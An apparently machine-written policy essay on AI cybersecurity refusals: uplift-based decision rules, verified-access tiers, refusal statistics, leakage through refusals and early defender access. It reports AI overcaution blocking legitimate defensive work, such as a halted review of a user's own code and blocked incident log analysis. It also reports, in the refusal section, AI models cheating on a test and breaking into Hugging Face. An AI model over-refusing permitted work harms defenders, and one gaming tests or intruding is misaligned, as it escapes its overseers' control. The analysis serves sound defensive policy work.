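| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, asking about historical flaws | Allow |

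The rule against "high-uplift" vulnerability finding uses other widely available models as its baseline. Anthropic doesn't aim to block lower-uplift finding, since it considers finding and responsibly disclosing flaws good for defenders overall. Under the decision rule, a flaw moves from the second category to the third when U becomes small. The release of a better open-weight model can therefore make a previously unacceptable request acceptable.

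Anthropic treats exploits differently, blocking their automatic generation because attackers can build them from public reports and patches. That is a good reason to block an exploit the day after a patch, but the rule also covers exploits that have been in free tools for years. It is still much easier to enforce than a rule against finding flaws that only this model could find. A classifier can recognise a request for an exploit from its wording, but it can't tell whether a program contains such a flaw until somebody has looked.

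Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking of low-risk requests a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

### Verified access

Most inputs to the decision rule depend on the flaw, but the number of attackers who get an answer also depends on who is allowed to ask. Suppose the developer checks the identity and work of the 1,000 people who ask on day 3. The checks keep out 95 per cent of the attackers and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the defenders. That leaves 792 defenders and, on average, half an attacker. The expected harm falls from $148,000 to about $7,000, while the benefit falls from $99,000 to $79,000. The benefit now exceeds the expected harm, so the model should answer the people who passed.

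*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses trusted access because the same request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verifying users changes what a model will do for them. In one example, a user requests a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a version scanner and rules for spotting attacks. With verified access, the same model wrote the exploit but still wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger checks, would run it.

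In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work such as developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, including requests for exploit chains and ways to bypass a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
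| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this barely changed the result. The refusals must therefore come mainly from the model's own training, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to remove them. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol refuses ordinary defensive work. It also measures only whether a model responded, not whether its answer was good.

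Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October. According to a later Anthropic help page, Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws, and Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. The US government helps review applicants for the highest level, Specialized Access.

Some defenders will always fail these checks. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic may reject an organisation if it can't confirm what the organisation does, or if a government might force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

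Some attackers will pass identity checks. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, was a senior manager at a defence contractor and would have passed almost any such check. Developers therefore also limit and monitor what verified users do. OpenAI allows trusted access only for internal work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. This matters because a verified account is worth much more to an attacker than an ordinary one.

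### Five requests compared

The table applies the decision rule and the three companies' approaches to five requests from an unverified user. Irregular's framework supports many policies, so its column shows what the scores would suggest.

| Request | Decision rule | Irregular | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit an embargoed flaw | Refuse | May allow a simple answer | Refuse the exploit, and the finding if other models can't do it | Probably refuse |
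| Write an exploit from yesterday's patch | Refuse, but explain how to patch | Depends on the policy | Refuse, but help with patching | Refuse, but offer safer help |
| Write an exploit for an old flaw with reliable public code | Usually answer | Depends on the policy | Refuse, but discuss the flaw | Refuse, but offer safer help |
| Write an exploit for an old flaw in equipment nobody can patch | Refuse, but suggest protections | Refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse |
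| Find a new flaw in the user's own code | Answer | Answer | Answer, unless uplift is high | May flag the request |

Every system is still exposed to the embargoed flaw, and the people who most need the details already have them. But neither the model nor its developer normally knows about the embargo. Anthropic's test doesn't require that knowledge, because it depends on whether other models could find the flaw. If a free model could find it, Anthropic would let its own model find it too, even under embargo. This is consistent with the decision rule as long as the baseline includes the free model.

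When a vulnerability was patched only yesterday, the companies disagree mainly about who may have an exploit for it. A verified user can get one from OpenAI to check that the patch works. A rule for detecting attacks is safer to provide, but it has to describe what an attack looks like, so it may reveal part of a trigger that the advisory left out.

The decision rule conflicts most with current practice on old flaws that already have public exploit code. The React flaw in OpenAI's example had been public for five months when the standard model refused to demonstrate it. Under Irregular's framework, a long, sophisticated exploit would score as complex even if anyone could download it. The companies' caution is partly justified, because published code often doesn't work and a model that repairs it adds uplift. But if the public exploit is reliable, refusing to reproduce it mostly inconveniences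 defenders.

An old flaw can be more dangerous than a new one if nobody can fix it. Suppose a controller in a pumping station has a flaw with a published exploit, and the model's uplift is again 0.07. The manufacturer has closed, so V stays at 1, and a successful attack would cost $5 million. The expected harm from each attacker's request is then about $360,000, compared with about $2,200 for the mail server on day 60. A policy that relaxes automatically as flaws age would be a serious mistake here. Anthropic avoids this by placing security tests of industrial control systems in its high-risk category. The model can still help the station's owner, for example by explaining how to disconnect the controller from the internet.

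Requests to check the user's own code should be easy to decide. If nobody else runs the program yet, finding its flaws helps the author a lot and gives an attacker nothing. Irregular's experts rated scanning private code for common flaws as contributing only minimally to an attack, and Anthropic lets all users look for flaws in their own source code. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to check his own project in November. It found one flaw, which he could fix with a single line, and then its safeguards stopped the work. He finished with the open-weight GLM-5.3. Cornelißen points out that this is one person's experience, and that Anthropic's usage policy doesn't prohibit testing systems you own.

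Anyone can also paste in Larkfield's source code and call it their own. A developer could compare submitted code with public repositories and ask for proof of ownership when it matches widely used software. A maintainer could prove ownership by linking the account that controls the repository. Most people with private projects would never notice the check.

### When refusals hinder defenders

The best-known complaint about refusals comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026 while cheating on a test. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.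 Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. They finished in hours a job that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this the strongest case yet of unequal access to models harming defenders. He points out that Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such restrictions, and thinks safeguards meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

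Under the decision rule, however, a model should have helped Hugging Face. An attacker learns very little from an explanation of commands he has already used, while the victim gains a great deal. The case is therefore good evidence against blocking requests just because they contain attack code, but weaker evidence against refusals based on uplift. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The case also doesn't show that criminals get around refusals, since OpenAI (2026) has confirmed that the intruders were its own models, running with reduced refusals for the test.

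Applying the right rule is harder. Anthropic's four-category scheme classes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. But according to its October help page, safeguards may interrupt malware analysis for users without verified access.

Verification would also have come too late if Hugging Face had applied during the attack. The intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to review applications within seven business days. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access after the attack. Organisations that may need such help should apply before an incident, and Hugging Face also advises them to have a capable model ready on their own computers. Developers could also offer victims fast, temporary access, limited to analysing records the victims already hold.

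### When a refusal reveals a secret

A refusal can reveal information if the model refuses only when it has something dangerous to say. Suppose one in 100 parts of a program contains a serious flaw that other models can't find. When asked to check a part, the model refuses 80 per cent of the time if it contains such a flaw and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After a refusal, the chance that the part contains a serious flaw rises from 1 per cent to

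0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05),

or about 14 per cent. The attacker still doesn't know what the flaw is, but he knows where to spend his time, which is often most of what a vague advisory gives away.

Refusals under Anthropic's rule against high-uplift vulnerability finding could reveal where serious flaws are, depending on how the classifiers apply it. A classifier that blocks the model after it has begun to find something reveals more than one that decides based on the request alone, which would treat every part of the program the same way. When Claude Code fixed one small flaw and then stopped, its user might reasonably have wondered whether the next flaw was serious, although the safety margin more likely explains why it stopped.

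A wide safety margin makes refusals less informative. If the model also refused half of the harmless requests, someone who saw a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw only from 1 to 1.6 per cent. But half of the defenders with harmless requests would get no answer. Refusing whole types of request, such as all exploits for browsers, hides which browser has the flaw but similarly leaves defenders with harmless requests unanswered.

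Developers should avoid giving a public model a list of embargoed flaws to refuse to discuss. Anyone could work out what is on the list by asking about many products and comparing the replies.

### When policies lag behind disclosure

The right decision for the mail server changed between day 3 and day 60, but a developer may review its refusal policy only every few months. On the figures above, patching alone would take about 53 days to make answering worthwhile, while a reliable public exploit would do so on the day it appeared. If the exploit came out on day 20 and the developer didn't notice until day 60, defenders would go without useful answers for 40 days.

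Lag can also make a policy too permissive. If the classifier recognises new flaws by their CVE numbers, it will miss flaws that have a public fix but no number yet. An attacker could ask the model to examine such a fix, and the developer would still consider the request routine.

A developer can respond faster if it puts a rule in a separate classifier, which it can update without changing the model. OpenAI's results suggest that refusals learned in training are much harder to switch off. Rules that depend on the date therefore belong in the classifier, while the model can learn permanent ones, such as never deploying ransomware.

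The developer can also decide in advance which events should prompt it to review a refusal. It might refuse to write exploits for a newly patched flaw by default, then review that refusal when a reliable exploit is published or a new open-weight model can write one. For equipment that nobody can patch, the refusal would have to stay in place indefinitely. Someone would still have to check that a public exploit works, but that is far less work than estimating uplift for every request.

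### Giving defenders access first

Verified access gives defenders answers that other people can't get yet. Project Glasswing went further and gave selected organisations a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, before Anthropic made anything comparable generally available.

Using data from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk compared 13 large American firms in the Glasswing programme with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. The number of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32. Vendors fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before.

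The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4 per cent, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably relative to other large non-Chinese firms. The share can fall without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit ten flaws out of 500, the share is 2 per cent. If a model then finds 500 more that attackers weren't using, the share falls to 1 per cent, though attackers still exploit the same ten.

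The extra disclosures at least don't seem to have caused a large increase in attacks. Mosk's data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. The benefits might also take longer to appear, since attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the programme began.

The comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent, although that comparison ended in May. Mosk couldn't observe when users installed the patches. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

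*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to explain why early access might help. In its model, a developer chooses how long defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

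If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. If we ignore the attacker's option of working from the patch, the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give the following times for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
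| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the AI to both sides speeds up both, but doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead by a week and a half. In this model, it still takes about nine weeks for all users to install the patch, so a short lead doesn't prevent every attack.

With two flaws, Landolt and colleagues found that the best head start was 24 weeks. It reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 when the model was released to everyone at once. Early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations with different estimates of the AI models' abilities.

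The exact length of the head start is much less reliable. The success rates came from five copies of GPT-5.1 playing different security experts, and the researchers had to assume a penalty for delaying the release. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was only 12 weeks. The researchers say their framework identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

They also assume that attackers stay a full generation behind throughout the head start. A theft, a leak or a rival could end it early. Open-weight models reach the hacking ability of the best closed models in roughly four to eight months, so an attacker might have an equivalent before the 168 days are over. Early access also helps only those who receive it, so a company like Larkfield, which is too small for a programme like Glasswing, would have to defend itself with older models until the general release.

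A developer could apply the same reasoning to individual answers by helping verified defenders with a newly patched flaw and refusing everyone else. It should lift the restriction once a freely available model can provide the same help, because refusing then gives defenders very little extra time.
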